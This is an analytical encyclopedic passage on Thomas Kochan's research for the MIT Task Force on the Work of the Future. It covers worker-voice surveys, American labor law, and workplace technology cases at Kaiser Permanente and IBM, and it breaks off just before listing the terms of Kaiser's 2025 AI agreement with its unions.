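# Thomas Kochan and the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future

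## The task force, Kochan's place in it and the labor law at issue

Thomas Kochan is an American scholar of industrial relations, the study of how workers, unions, employers and governments settle the terms of employment. He worked for decades at the MIT Sloan School of Management, where he held the George Maverick Bunker chair and co-directed the Institute for Work and Employment Research. From 2018 to 2020 he was a member of the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future, a faculty group that studied how new technology was changing jobs. He supplied much of its research on worker voice, which means workers' efforts, alone or together, to influence workplace matters that concern them or their employer.

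### Why MIT convened the task force

The task force grew out of public fear of automation. In *The work of the future*, Rafael Reif (2019), then MIT's president, recalled that in 2017 people increasingly feared a future in which machines did many human jobs, and that for many the worst part was a sense of powerlessness. In his 2017 op-ed, *Transformative automation is coming. The impact is up to us*, Reif had asked what schools, companies and unions could do about it. One of his questions was whether workers could help develop automating technologies that would complement them instead of making them obsolete. Much of Kochan's work for the task force bears on that question.

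MIT's provost, Martin Schmidt, announced the task force in a letter of February 27, 2018, *MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future*. He asked it to find out how emerging technologies were changing work and the skills it demands, how to steer innovation so that it adds to human abilities, and how civic institutions could spread the gains. He also warned that MIT's own inventions might widen inequality if left to market forces alone. MIT News reported on the day of the launch that the task force planned two years of research, periodic findings and a book for general readers. It was modeled on earlier MIT studies of the American economy, going back to *Made in America*, a 1989 book on industrial competitiveness.

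Professors David Autor, a labor economist, and David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology, co-chaired the task force. Elisabeth Reynolds, who ran MIT's Industrial Performance Center, was its executive director. Kochan was on the first list of members, along with roboticists, political scientists, a neuroscientist and an anthropologist. By the fall of 2019, when it issued its interim report (MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future, 2019), the task force had more than twenty faculty members from twelve departments.

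In October 2018 MIT News published the names of the task force's outside advisory board. *The Work of the Future* (Autor, Mindell and Reynolds, 2020), the task force's final report, lists 22 members. Thirteen came from companies, including William Clay Ford Jr. of Ford, Ginni Rometty of IBM, Jeff Wilke of Amazon and Eric Schmidt of Alphabet. Two came from unions: Liz Shuler, then secretary-treasurer of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and David Rolf, founder of SEIU 775, a union of care workers. The board did not write the task force's reports.

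### What Kochan wrote for it

Kochan's first contribution was a December 2018 memo on technology and work systems, written with the economists Susan Helper and John Van Reenen and the doctoral student Alexander Kowalski. A work system is the way a workplace organizes tasks, skills, teams and management practices around a technology. The same four people wrote *Interdependence of Technology and Work Systems* (Kochan, Helper and colleagues, 2020), which the task force issued in January 2020 as the first in its series of working papers.

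Kochan's main statement on policy was the research brief *Worker Voice, Representation, and Implications for Public Policies* (Kochan, 2020), released on July 8, 2020. It summarized two national surveys on the say workers have and want at work, and proposed a broad set of changes to American labor law. Kochan conducted both surveys with other researchers, and the first, from 2017, predates the task force. According to MIT Sloan's *A new survey takes the pulse of worker voice in America*, his research team started it because almost no data on the subject existed apart from surveys in 1977 and 1995.

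Two company case studies followed. Kochan, Anubhav Arora and Barbara Dyer published one on new clinics at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente on November 24, 2020, and Kochan and Fei Qin published another on employee training at IBM on December 15, according to the publication list of the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future. Both came out after the task force's final report of November 17, though the report already drew on their findings. IBM's executive chairman sat on the advisory board while Kochan and Qin studied her company. This connection is relevant when weighing a favorable account of IBM's training, though it is not evidence of interference.

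Kochan alone is responsible for the views in the research brief, which carries a notice that they are "solely those of the author." Shuler, Rolf, Autor and Reynolds commented on drafts, and the Ford Foundation, whose president was on the advisory board, paid part of the cost. Kochan shares credit equally with his co-authors for the surveys, the paper on work systems and the case studies. Autor, Mindell and Reynolds wrote the final report. They present its conclusions as the task force's, credit Kochan by name for the survey findings and the Kaiser study, and cite his brief in their notes. None of this makes him an author of their recommendations or shows that he agreed with all of them.

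### The final report's argument

Autor and colleagues find little support for the fear that had moved Reif to act. They argue that automation takes over tasks while other forces create work. People become more productive at the tasks that remain, as roofers did with pneumatic nail guns. Higher productivity also raises incomes, and people spend the extra money on things that other people must make or do. Finally, new technology creates new occupations. By their count, more than 60% of the jobs Americans did in 2018 were of kinds that did not exist in 1940.

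They concede that no economic law guarantees this balance. Their chart of employment since 1890 also supports their case less than they suggest, because the long rise comes entirely from women. Women's employment rate rose from 18% to 57% by 2015, while men's fell from 84% to 69%. Their view that the effects of AI would unfold gradually dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and rests on early uses of AI in fields such as insurance and health care.

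They did find a problem with pay. From 1948 to 1978, American output per hour of work rose by 108%, and the average compensation of production and nonsupervisory workers rose by 95%. From 1978 to 2016, output per hour rose by another 66%, but average compensation for the same group rose by only 10% and median compensation for all workers by 9%. Average compensation across the whole workforce roughly kept up with productivity until the early 2000s, because the pay of highly educated workers climbed steeply. For the first two decades, the gap between productivity and typical pay therefore mostly reflected growing inequality among workers. Labor's share of national income fell later, and the three authors do not regard that as the main cause of the gap.

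Autor and colleagues call these figures approximate, because no single cost-of-living index can capture four decades of change in what people buy. They think the median worker's purchasing power probably grew by more than 9%, but that productivity probably grew faster than measured too, so they still conclude that the two diverged. They note that this also happened in other countries. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, compared 24 countries between 1995 and 2013. In the United States, productivity grew by 1.8% a year and the median wage by 0.5%, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. Only Poland and Korea had larger gaps. The gap was 0.7 points in Canada, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, and 0.2 points in Germany, Austria and Norway.

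They infer from that pattern that something these countries share, most likely technology, explains part of the gap. Computers made educated workers more productive and made many others easier to replace. Imports from China eliminated at least a million American manufacturing jobs in the 2000s. Other rich countries also faced digital technology and global competition, but most did better by their workers, so the three authors look for what was different in the United States.

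Their first answer is the decline of collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates pay and conditions for workers with one or more employers. The share of American workers covered by bargaining agreements fell from 26% in 1979 to 12% in 2017. In the private sector, coverage fell from 21% to 6% by 2019. Among comparable countries, only Britain had such a large proportional drop. The federal minimum wage lost about 35% of its real value between 1979 and 2020. Congress did not extend standard job protections to the growing number of contract, temporary and gig workers, and it opened the country to more trade without doing much for the people who lost jobs as a result.

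A comparison of this kind cannot show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for, and Autor and colleagues assign no shares. The causes also overlap. Autor and colleagues attribute the fall in bargaining coverage partly to employers' resistance, weak enforcement and an outdated law, and partly to foreign competition and the shift of jobs away from manufacturing, which would have hurt unions under almost any law. In his brief, Kochan defines worker power as workers' ability to get an employer to do what it would not do on its own, and he counts its loss as only one of several contributors to stagnant pay.

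The three authors test the argument that inequality is necessary for growth and opportunity. They find that American employment rates are middling for a rich country, and that an American child from the poorest fifth of families is about half as likely to reach the top fifth as a similar Canadian child. Their evidence on growth is thinner, and they acknowledge that cross-country studies of whether inequality helps or harms it are inconclusive. Still, they see no sign that the United States would have to give up innovation to treat workers better. Their recommendations cover training, job quality (which includes labor law) and public support for innovation.

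### The National Labor Relations Act

The law in question is the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935, also known as the Wagner Act, which governs union organizing and collective bargaining in most of the private sector. Kochan and the task force's final report both call for Congress to change it, and both focus on what it fails to do.

Under the Act, workers normally get a union through an election held in a bargaining unit, the group of employees the union would represent. If more than half of those voting say yes, the union bargains for everyone in the unit, including those who voted no. If the union loses, even with 45% of the vote, nobody in the unit has representation, which here means a group or organization that speaks for workers collectively.

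Winning a union election does not guarantee a contract. Kochan cites a study by John-Paul Ferguson of organizing drives between 1999 and 2004, in which only 20% of the unions that filed for an election got a contract. The rate was below 10% where someone had charged the employer with an unfair labor practice. Kochan concludes that employers and their advisers, not the workforce, have the dominant say. The figures are consistent with that conclusion but do not prove it, since the other 80% would also include unions that had too little support.

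Once a union is in place, the Act requires the employer to negotiate over wages, hours and working conditions, which lawyers call the mandatory subjects of bargaining. Kochan explains that the choice or design of a new technology is generally not a mandatory subject, but its effects on pay, hours and conditions are. A hospital that buys scheduling software may therefore have to bargain over the shifts that result, but not over which software to buy or what it should do. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kochan objected that such bargaining comes after the employer has made the key decisions. In 2020 he saw considerable uncertainty over whether employers must negotiate about who owns the performance data that digital surveillance and algorithms collect, and how managers may use it.

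The Act also prohibits an employer from setting up or dominating a labor organization. Congress included the ban in 1935 to stop companies from using unions they controlled to keep independent ones out. In Germany, many workplaces have a works council, a body elected by the employees that management must inform or consult. Under this ban, a nonunion American company that set up a similar body would risk breaking the law. In their recommendations, Autor and colleagues write that it is illegal for workers to create works councils at nonunion businesses, but the prohibition applies to employers, as Kochan states in his notes. Employees may form a committee of their own, but management may not run it and does not have to consult it. The Act does not address whether employees may sit on a company's board of directors.

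The NLRA has also never covered agricultural or domestic workers. Autor and colleagues attribute this to Southern members of Congress who wanted to deny the new protections to Black workers, who made up the great majority of farm and household workers in the South. Coverage in its present form might not help these workers much, because the Act assumes one employer with many employees, while someone who cleans for eight households has eight employers. Exclusion also leaves workers free to use tactics that the Act prohibits. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a group of farmworkers, has pressed retail chains to pay more for produce so that growers can raise wages. This would be illegal if the Act covered farmworkers, because the retailers are the growers' customers and not the workers' employers.

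The final report's history of the National Labor Relations Act needs correcting. In their recommendations, Autor and colleagues write that Congress has amended the Act only once in 85 years, and then to weaken it. In an earlier chapter they write more carefully that the only substantial amendment was the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted some union activities. Taft–Hartley also removed supervisors and independent contractors from coverage. But Congress amended the Act again in 1959 through the Landrum–Griffin Act, which tightened the limits on boycotts and picketing and allowed construction unions to sign agreements with builders before hiring begins. In 1974 Congress extended the Act to nonprofit hospitals, giving their employees bargaining rights, so the amendments did not all weaken the law. The complaint that the Act is old is better supported, because it still relies on the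 1935 arrangement in which a union that wins a majority bargains for a defined group of employees.

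## Two national surveys of the say workers have and want

Kochan's evidence that workers want a different law comes mostly from two national surveys that he and his co-authors ran in 2017 and 2018.

In his brief, Kochan distinguishes voice, power and representation, because workers can have one without the others. Suppose a hospital manager asks a nurse about new scheduling software, hears her objections and buys it anyway. The nurse has voice but no power. If a nurses' committee raised the same objections, the nurses would also have representation, but they would still have no power unless the committee could impose consequences on the hospital for ignoring them.

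### The voice gap in 2017

*Worker Voice in America* (Kochan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports the first survey, which covered nearly 4,000 working adults. The researchers asked people how much say or influence they had on each of a long list of workplace issues, and how much they thought they ought to have. Workers who had less say on an issue than they thought they ought to have had a voice gap on that issue, and the published figure is the share of workers with a gap.

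This measure counts how many people have less say than they want, but not how large the shortfall is. Someone who wants slightly more say over training counts the same as someone who has none and wants a great deal. The gap also depends on expectations, so a workforce that had given up hope of influencing anything would show no gap.

A majority of workers had a voice gap on benefits, pay, promotions, job security, respect, protection against abuse and the role of new technology. MIT Sloan put the largest gaps, on pay and working conditions, at up to 60%. Between a third and a half had a gap on safety, training, discrimination, conflict resolution, their employer's values and the quality of its products or services. Kochan points out that unions don't usually bargain over many of these issues. He and his co-authors concluded that no single channel for voice would suit all workers or all issues.

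### How many workers want a union

The researchers also repeated a question from surveys of the 1970s and 1990s, which asked people how they would vote in a union election at their workplace. Among nonunion workers, 48% said they would vote for a union, compared with about a third in the earlier surveys. Among union members, 83% said they would vote to keep their union.

Kochan combines the two answers to estimate that over half the workforce would prefer to have a union. About one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so nonunion workers contribute 43.2 points (0.9 × 48) and members contribute 8.3 (0.1 × 83), for a total of 51.5%. If 46% of nonunion workers had said yes instead of 48%, the total would have been 49.7%. A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about a point and a half, and weighting usually widens it, so "about half" would be a safer description.

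The wording of the question matters more than the arithmetic. In a 2024 report for the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, John Ahlquist, Jacob Grumbach and Kochan noted that the 2017 survey had no "don't know" option. Only 3% of respondents refused to answer, and the rest split 48% to 52%. Four surveys between 2018 and 2023 offered that option, and in three of them "don't know" was the most common answer by a wide margin. Most of the people who chose it seem to have been truly undecided, since over 80% of those asked in a 2022 survey which way they leaned said they were uncertain.

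Support for unions among nonunion workers has risen since the 1970s even when people aren't forced to choose. Among those who took a side in 1977, opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly 2.4 to 1, which puts support at about 30%. The comparable figure for 2017 is 48%. Still, Ahlquist, Grumbach and Kochan are more confident that opposition has fallen than that firm support has grown. They call the undecided the "union curious" and warn that some of the increase in "don't know" answers may come from the move to online surveys, where respondents can see that option on the screen.

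### Choosing between invented organizations

When the first results came out, Kochan told MIT Sloan that exactly what workers expected unions to do was "an open question." Hertel-Fernandez, Kimball and Kochan (2020) tried to answer it with a second survey, reported in *What Forms of Representation Do American Workers Want?* Alexander Hertel-Fernandez is a political scientist at Columbia University, and William Kimball was then at MIT. Hertel-Fernandez wrote in an essay for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2020), which helped pay for the work, that the three researchers also wanted to learn which labor law reforms would best match workers' preferences.

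In the fall of 2018, NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, questioned 4,203 employed people below the executive level. Each respondent saw four pairs of hypothetical labor organizations. The researchers told respondents that the organizations would represent employees at their workplace and were "not necessarily unions." A computer randomly chose each organization's features, including who could join, who had to pay dues, whether it bargained, what services it offered and whether it threatened strikes. Respondents picked the organization in each pair that they would be more likely to join, then chose the monthly dues they would pay to each, from nothing to $400, assuming a salary of $50,000.

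Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because the features are assigned at random, the organizations that bargain and those that do not have, on average, the same mix of other features. If respondents more often pick the ones that bargain, bargaining must be the reason. The difference in how often they pick each kind measures how much weight workers give to bargaining, without asking them to rank the features. With two organizations in each of four pairs, the design produced up to 33,624 judgments.

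In the conference version of the paper, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues report these effects on workers' choices:

| Feature | Compared with | Effect on being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance and retirement savings that workers keep between jobs | No extra benefits | More than +16 |
| Collective bargaining, in any of three forms | No bargaining | More than +12 |
| Extra unemployment benefits | No extra benefits | +12 |
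| Training or help finding a job | No extra benefits | About +12 |
| Voluntary dues, or dues only from those who receive benefits | Mandatory dues | Nearly +10 |
| Discounts on products and services | No extra benefits | About +8 |
| Legal information or representation | No legal help | About +5 to +6 |
| A chance to recommend improvements in daily work | No involvement | About +5 |
| Advising top management, joint committees or seats on the board | No role | +3 to +4 |
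| Campaigning for pro-worker politicians | No political activity | About −3 |
| Threatening strikes if needed | Never doing so | About −3 |

The three forms of bargaining covered all workers at one employer, only the dues-paying members there, or a whole region and industry. Workers liked the third form, called sectoral bargaining, about as much as the more familiar first form.

In the summary of his brief, Kochan reports strong support for bargaining, for services and for broader roles in an organization's decisions. He overstates the support for broader roles. Workers preferred organizations with a formal role in top management's decisions to those without one, but this feature had at most a third of the effect of bargaining and about half the effect of shopping discounts. Its description mentioned decisions about "how to use technology," the subject that most concerned the task force.

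The same figures qualify the article's main finding, that workers would be even more willing to join organizations that current law and practice do not provide, because insurance and other services account for much of that appeal. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that some unions already provide health insurance and pensions through plans covering several employers, though the law limits what unions can offer on their own. Respondents also learned who would pay dues to the hypothetical organizations but not how much, so they could choose portable health insurance without weighing its cost.

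The preferences were similar across most groups, including Democrats and Republicans. Strikes and politics were the main exceptions. The threat of a strike strongly deterred Republicans, while Democrats were roughly neutral. Workers with union experience viewed strikes more favorably than those without it, and strike threats did not make an organization less appealing to workers with little influence over their jobs.

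### From survey answers to new institutions

A hypothetical vote has no campaign before it, and Kochan concedes in his brief that the "over half" figure estimates workers' preferences before they hear the arguments for and against unions. In a real election the employer usually argues against the union, and some of the 48% would change their minds or stay silent. Ahlquist, Grumbach and Kochan note that most organizers will not make a drive public until at least 70% of the workforce has signed a card of interest. National support is also spread unevenly, and by law each bargaining unit votes separately, so many workplaces would have no majority for a union even if half the country's workers wanted one.

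Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues have a reasonable defense of asking hypothetical questions. Records of actual union elections cover only workplaces where organizers had enough support to hold one, so they are a poor guide to workers elsewhere. American union elections also don't offer sectoral bargaining or a seat on the board, and researchers cannot observe people joining organizations that the law makes almost impossible to build. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues accept that many respondents had probably never thought seriously about these choices. But they argue that random answers would have pushed the measured effects toward zero, and that respondents gave consistent reasons when asked to explain their choices in their own words. They also argue that a good organizing campaign could change opinions in the other direction, especially about strikes.

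The voice gap does not show which institution would satisfy workers who want more say. A worker who wants more influence over technology might be satisfied with a manager who listens, a staff committee, a union contract or a seat on the board. MIT Sloan reported that very few respondents in 2017 had any experience or knowledge of forms of voice other than unions, so workers had little basis for comparing the options.

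Some evidence links the gap to the wish for a union. In the 2022 survey, which covered five industries known for low wages, nonunion workers with no say on any of the listed issues were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to support a union than those with the right amount of say. The comparison controls for age, industry, education and party, but some other feature of a bad job could still lead workers to give both answers. Many of the same workers also doubted that a union would help with particular problems, with between 41% and 51% expecting it to make no difference to job security, training or safety.

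The second survey goes further by comparing specific institutions. But the researchers asked which of two organizations a worker would be *more likely* to join, without the option of joining neither, so the answers rank the organizations but don't show how many people would join any of them. The dues question partly addresses this, since respondents could answer zero. The pattern was much the same when the researchers looked only at whether people would pay anything.

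Workers' dislike of strikes creates a problem for Kochan's definition of power. Collective bargaining was among the most popular features and strike threats among the least, yet the threat of a strike has historically been a large part of why employers bargained seriously. Respondents could choose an organization that negotiated over pay and promised never to strike, without being told why an employer would give way to it. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues call the result "somewhat paradoxical" and see the same tension in electoral politics, which unions may need to win back legal rights.

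The penalty for strike threats is small enough for bargaining and services to outweigh it, and it disappeared when respondents decided how much to pay in dues. In the brief, Kochan adds that opposition to strikes and politics matters less for organizations that combine bargaining, services and a role in decisions. These answers show that workers would tolerate an organization that strikes, but not that they would walk out themselves. The surveys also included no question about what would replace the strike as a source of power.

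### Surveys of 2025 and 2026

Interest in unions still far exceeds membership. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Workers’ resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*, 10.0% of workers belonged to a union that year and 11.2% had union representation, while 68% of Americans approved of unions. The institute's analysts estimate that 43% of nonunion workers would vote for a union, compared with 27% in 1977 and 31% in 1994, and conclude that more than 50 million people wanted a union but could not get one.

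The 43% is weaker evidence than the 2017 figure. It comes from a 2023 survey of 521 nonunion workers recruited through Prolific, an online labor market, and a person who would vote yes has not necessarily tried to form a union. In a separate paper, the Economic Policy Institute calculates that 48.7% of workers would be in unions if everyone who would vote yes joined, assuming every current member stayed. Replacing that assumption with Kochan's 83% gives 47% support, just short of the majority he estimated. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that only 35% of nonunion workers would vote for a union. Those who would not most often cited unions' involvement in politics. Potential members preferred, by three to one, an organization that kept to workplace issues, which fits the second survey's result on election campaigns.

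Evidence for the voice gap has held up better. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2025) drew on a random sample of 18,429 workers. Among employees, 55% reported limited input on decisions about technology, and 48% lacked the say they thought they should have over working conditions. The two surveys used different questions, so their results can't show a trend since 2017. Kochan and Hertel-Fernandez were among the experts who helped design the Gallup survey, so this larger test of their idea is not fully independent.

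Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan (2026), in *The Worker Voice Gap*, found that nearly three-quarters of workers wanted more say over pay, working conditions and new technology. Workers with a larger gap between the say they had and the say they wanted tended to have lower job satisfaction, more anxiety and a feeling of being physically unsafe, even when compared with people in similar jobs. The Upjohn Institute, a partner in the job quality study, links the paper to that study's data. Díaz‐Linhart, Kochan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Voice Gap Influence Workers’ Job Attitudes and Well‐Being?*, looked for similar links in a survey of 1,307 workers. According to MIT Sloan's summary, workers with larger gaps had more burnout and were more interested in quitting. Neither study establishes that giving workers more say would improve these outcomes, since a badly run workplace could cause both the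 gap and the poor outcomes.

The 2026 results complicate the case for union representation. Workers with a union felt they had more influence over pay than nonunion workers did, but they reported larger gaps between the say they had and the say they wanted on working conditions and technology. Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan attribute part of this to higher expectations, since people who have had some say may come to want more. The pattern also fits Kochan's complaint that unions have a firm legal right to bargain over pay but a much weaker one over the choice of technology.

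The provisions in a union's contract may matter more. In the appendix to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), Hertel-Fernandez reports on a 2025 survey of more than 1,400 union members. He counted up to six kinds of contract provision on automated management and surveillance, and asked members to rate on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they had meaningful input into the use of technology. Each additional provision was associated with a rating 0.21 points higher, after he controlled for demographics, sector and union. A member with all six would therefore score about 1.3 points higher than a member with none. Unions that involve their members more may also be more likely to win such provisions, so the provisions may explain only part of the difference.

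## Giving workers a say before new technology is chosen

Most workers in Kochan's 2017 survey had less say over new technology than they thought they should. Kochan argues that this hurts employers too, because the results of a technology depend on the work system around it, and workers know things about that system that designers and managers do not. Involving workers early should therefore raise productivity and improve jobs. Kochan and colleagues' paper on technology and work systems gathers the evidence that work systems matter. The claim about early involvement comes from Kochan's research brief and his study of Kaiser Permanente, and has less evidence behind it.

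### What the car plants showed

In the 1980s General Motors spent more than $50 billion on advanced technology for its plants because Japanese carmakers were building better cars with higher productivity. At some of GM's most modern plants, the robots were often idle or under repair, and in some cases workers went back to doing the job by hand. At the end of the decade, GM was still the highest-cost car manufacturer in America.

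During the same decade, GM and Toyota reopened a GM plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called NUMMI. Fremont had been one of GM's worst plants for productivity, quality and labor relations. Toyota ran the plant with its own production system, but kept the same union leaders and most of the workforce, and added little new technology. Within two years, NUMMI had the highest productivity and quality of any car producer in the United States.

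NUMMI's success makes it hard to blame the old plant's results on its workers. But Toyota replaced the management, the production methods and the approach to labor relations all at once, so NUMMI's success does not show which of these changes mattered. John Paul MacDuffie, who had begun studying Japanese-owned plants as an MIT graduate student, examined that question with colleagues in an international study of assembly plants. They found that the best productivity and quality came from combining flexible automation with flexible work and supportive personnel practices, not from having the most automation.

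Economists call such investments complements, meaning each raises the return on the other. Suppose new software alone would raise a clinic's output by 2% and retraining alone would raise it by 1%. If the two are complements, doing both would raise output by more than 3%.

Kochan and colleagues found the same pattern in research on computers. Some firms spent huge sums on them with little effect, while others spent little and gained a lot. Listed American companies that invested in both computers and new work practices were more productive than those that invested in only one. Studies in France and Britain had similar results. A 2012 study by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, who is one of Kochan's co-authors, found that computers raised productivity only in firms that managed people very well. Better people management could have closed half the gap in productivity growth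 between Europe and the United States in the decade after 1995.

This evidence broadly supports the importance of work systems, but much of it has little to do with worker voice. In the 2012 study, good management included engaging workers, but also careful hiring and firing and merit-based pay, which an employer can adopt without consulting anyone. At NUMMI, the production system came from Toyota, not from the workers. A company could accept all of it and still let managers choose the technology alone. Kochan and his co-authors also drew mostly on evidence about older technologies and left open whether the findings would apply to AI and robotics.

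The argument that workers have useful knowledge comes from the same research. In 1986 MacDuffie and Haruo Shimada, a Japanese professor visiting MIT, studied the American plants of Honda, Nissan and Toyota. They reported that American engineers saw people as a source of unpredictable variation that good design would minimize. Japanese engineers expected workers to improve the system by "giving wisdom to the machines," and relied on their skill and motivation to catch defects and keep production running with very little stock.

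### Kaiser Permanente's Health Hubs

Kaiser also put technology first when it spent more than $5 billion on electronic medical records between 2002 and 2008, largely without redesigning the work around them. In *A Case Study of Integrating Technology and Work Systems*, Arora, Dyer and Kochan (2020) examined how Kaiser's Southern California region tried to do better with the Health Hub, a new type of outpatient clinic. Planning began in 2013, the first Hub opened in 2015, and eighteen were running by 2019.

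Regional managers and their design consultants first looked for what was wrong with the old clinics by observing and interviewing patients, doctors, staff and union representatives, and by holding surveys, focus groups and workshops. Patients disliked waiting without information and having a nurse take their vital signs where other people could overhear. Doctors ran between their offices and exam rooms to type notes on desktop computers. The planners then built a mock clinic in a temporary warehouse, where patients and staff tried out the layout, technology and new routines together.

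Meanwhile, a committee of managers, frontline workers and union representatives worked out what jobs the clinics would need. It drafted job descriptions, pay changes and training plans, which management then negotiated with each union. Receptionists would leave their desks and help patients with tablets and self-service kiosks. Some nurses and medical assistants would train to draw blood and take X-rays as well as check patients in.

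Each new clinic began recruiting volunteers from existing clinics six to eight months before it opened. A small group of doctors, staff and technicians trained first, in a one-day session at a replica clinic and later in a three-day workshop. There they simulated whole visits, with colleagues playing the patients, and adjusted the routines before teaching them to everyone else.

Staff could also change the design after a clinic opened. The Chino Grand clinic tested a plan for nurses to work as a shared team, then went back to pairing one nurse with each doctor. At La Habra, nurses fixed a height scale to a doorjamb so they could measure patients as they walked in. But management had already decided to build a new kind of clinic, and the committee's work normally begins with a regional leader presenting management's strategy. So the staff and unions had an early say over jobs, layout and routines,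 and much less over the strategy.

Consultation also took time. Union leaders worried that the X-ray and blood-drawing role would endanger laboratory technicians' jobs and insisted on formal bargaining over it. Kaiser had also created this better-paid job without a program to train existing employees for it. The manager in charge of the region's strategic projects concluded that it is never too early to involve unions, and that everything takes longer than expected when they are involved.

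Arora and colleagues interviewed 73 people at six Hubs and four older clinics in early 2020, after 21 preliminary interviews with Kaiser leaders and industry experts. They also walked through the clinics as a patient would and counted four stops in a typical Hub visit, compared with as many as seven in the older clinics. They did not interview patients, assessed satisfaction "anecdotally," and report no measurements of health, cost, productivity or staff turnover. Many staff enjoyed the teamwork and the freedom to move around. Others found it stressful to be always in view, and one nurse said that some colleagues who had tried the new clinics were "miserable." A doctor at Aliso Viejo expected the building to be glitzier but the care to be the same.

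Kaiser's regional leaders proposed the clinics for the study, and local managers chose whom the researchers could interview. Most of the staff had volunteered to work there, and the physician in charge at La Habra had deliberately invited doctors who were comfortable with technology. A trust run by Kaiser and the unions paid for the research. All of this makes a favorable picture more likely. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that selection may explain some of the staff's confidence with technology, and they call the paper only a first step toward a more rigorous evaluation. The paper is good evidence that a large employer can design technology, jobs and training together with its unions, but it cannot show that doing so makes the clinics perform better.

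Kaiser is also an unusual employer. It receives a fixed sum per patient, so it has less reason than most American providers to sell as many services as possible. It has worked in partnership with its unions since 1997, and its union contracts protect workers from losing their jobs to new technology. Arora and colleagues agree that such partnerships are rare, and see the case as a reason for American unions and employers to collaborate more.

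### When the technology removes the job

Early involvement is easiest to defend when workers and their employer both gain from a better design. If a technology's main benefit is reducing the number of workers the employer needs, workers have good reason to oppose it, and consulting them earlier will not change that. They also will not willingly share what they know about their jobs if it helps the employer eliminate those jobs.

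Kochan proposes combining a say in the technology with protection for the people it displaces. His model outside health care is UNITE HERE, a union of hotel and food-service workers, which in 2018 won up to six months' notice of new technology from some employers. According to Kochan, its agreements with Las Vegas casinos and chains such as Marriott and Hilton also cover a voice in early design, training before the technology arrives, reassignment to other jobs, and help for people who lose theirs. The terms he lists give workers time to negotiate and prepare, and make displacement more expensive for the employer, but none would let the union refuse a technology.

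Reassignment works only if people can learn the new job and the employer rewards them for it. Qin and Kochan (2020), in *The Learning System at IBM*, studied an online system that recommends courses and awards digital badges for completing them. They followed 14,008 technical salespeople, who help customers choose IBM products, from January 2014 to September 2019. Sales relative to target were 5% higher for people with five badges, the average number, than for those with none. These targets determine part of their pay. The odds of promotion in the following year were 1.62 times as high for people who spent at least 60 hours a year on courses as for those who spent less than 40. For someone who would otherwise have a 7.7% chance of promotion, that would mean about 12%.

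Qin and Kochan write of the "effects" of learning. They measured learning before the promotions and controlled for length of service, salary level and past performance, but ambitious employees may take more courses and also win more promotions for other reasons. IBM also feeds records of new skills into the software that advises managers on raises, so the company may be rewarding the badges themselves as well as any improvement they bring. The people in the study were skilled professionals, not hotel clerks whose work a kiosk might take over. They could choose among more than 300,000 courses and other materials, but the study does not cover whether they had any say over IBM's technology, so it supports the case for training much more than the case for early involvement.

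IBM has since tied pay more closely to skills, which now affect employees' base pay and are part of how the company evaluates them (HR Brew, 2026). According to the same article, IBM's chief executive said in May 2025 that AI had replaced the work of several hundred human resources employees, which allowed the company to hire more programmers and salespeople. Total employment at a company may not fall in such cases, but particular people can still lose their jobs unless the company retrains them for the new ones.

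### Less time than the task force expected

In its 2020 final report, the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future found that decades often pass before an invention is widely used and affects workers. The task force saw this delay as an opportunity to develop policies and skills that would steer the technology, but warned that there was "no time to spare" in preparing.

AI has since spread much faster than that. Within four years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, most organizations were using AI in some form. The expectation has been more accurate about changes inside workplaces, where few companies have reorganized their operations around AI and most have seen no measurable effect on profits. So far AI has changed the tasks within jobs more often than it has eliminated whole jobs. Companies have been slower to fit AI into their work than to adopt it, as one would expect from Kochan's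 argument about work systems.

Quick adoption makes it harder to involve workers early. Kaiser took about two years to get from its first plans to its first Health Hub, and an AI vendor may change its product several times in that period. Workers also start using AI tools on their own, before anyone has consulted them or their managers.

Kochan has adapted his ideas to generative AI. In 2024 he and five co-authors published *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI*. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI in Healthcare* credits that paper for an "integrated strategy" of technology design and implementation. That fall he presented a four-part framework to Kaiser's managers and union leaders. Workers would first help identify the problem a technology should solve, then take part in its design, receive education and training, and finally get help with the transition if their jobs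 changed. Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its employees, had this framework to work from when they negotiated over AI in 2025.

### The Kaiser agreement on AI

In *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) describe those talks from direct observation. A group of managers and union representatives spent more than 150 hours discussing AI, separately from the contentious bargaining over pay. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs and why before anyone proposes terms.

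The unions and managers disagreed mainly about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted to take part from the time Kaiser defines a problem and considers possible solutions. Managers doubted that this was feasible, because some plans are confidential and many parts of the company make decisions about technology. They also wanted to move quickly. Kochan and colleagues report that both sides recognized that leaving workers out often causes delays.

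That reply to the objection about speed is plausible, and GM, for example, spent quickly on robots that sat idle and got slow results. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reports that the researchers also found frontline workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them. But neither Kaiser study compares how long projects take with and without consultation. The trade-off probably differs by technology, since a mistake in a hospital's records system is much harder to reverse than one in a tool for summarizing meetings.

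The negotiators settled the AI terms in August 2025. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026), union members ratified the contracts in April 2026, after nearly 11 months of negotiations. The terms, set out in Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), include:

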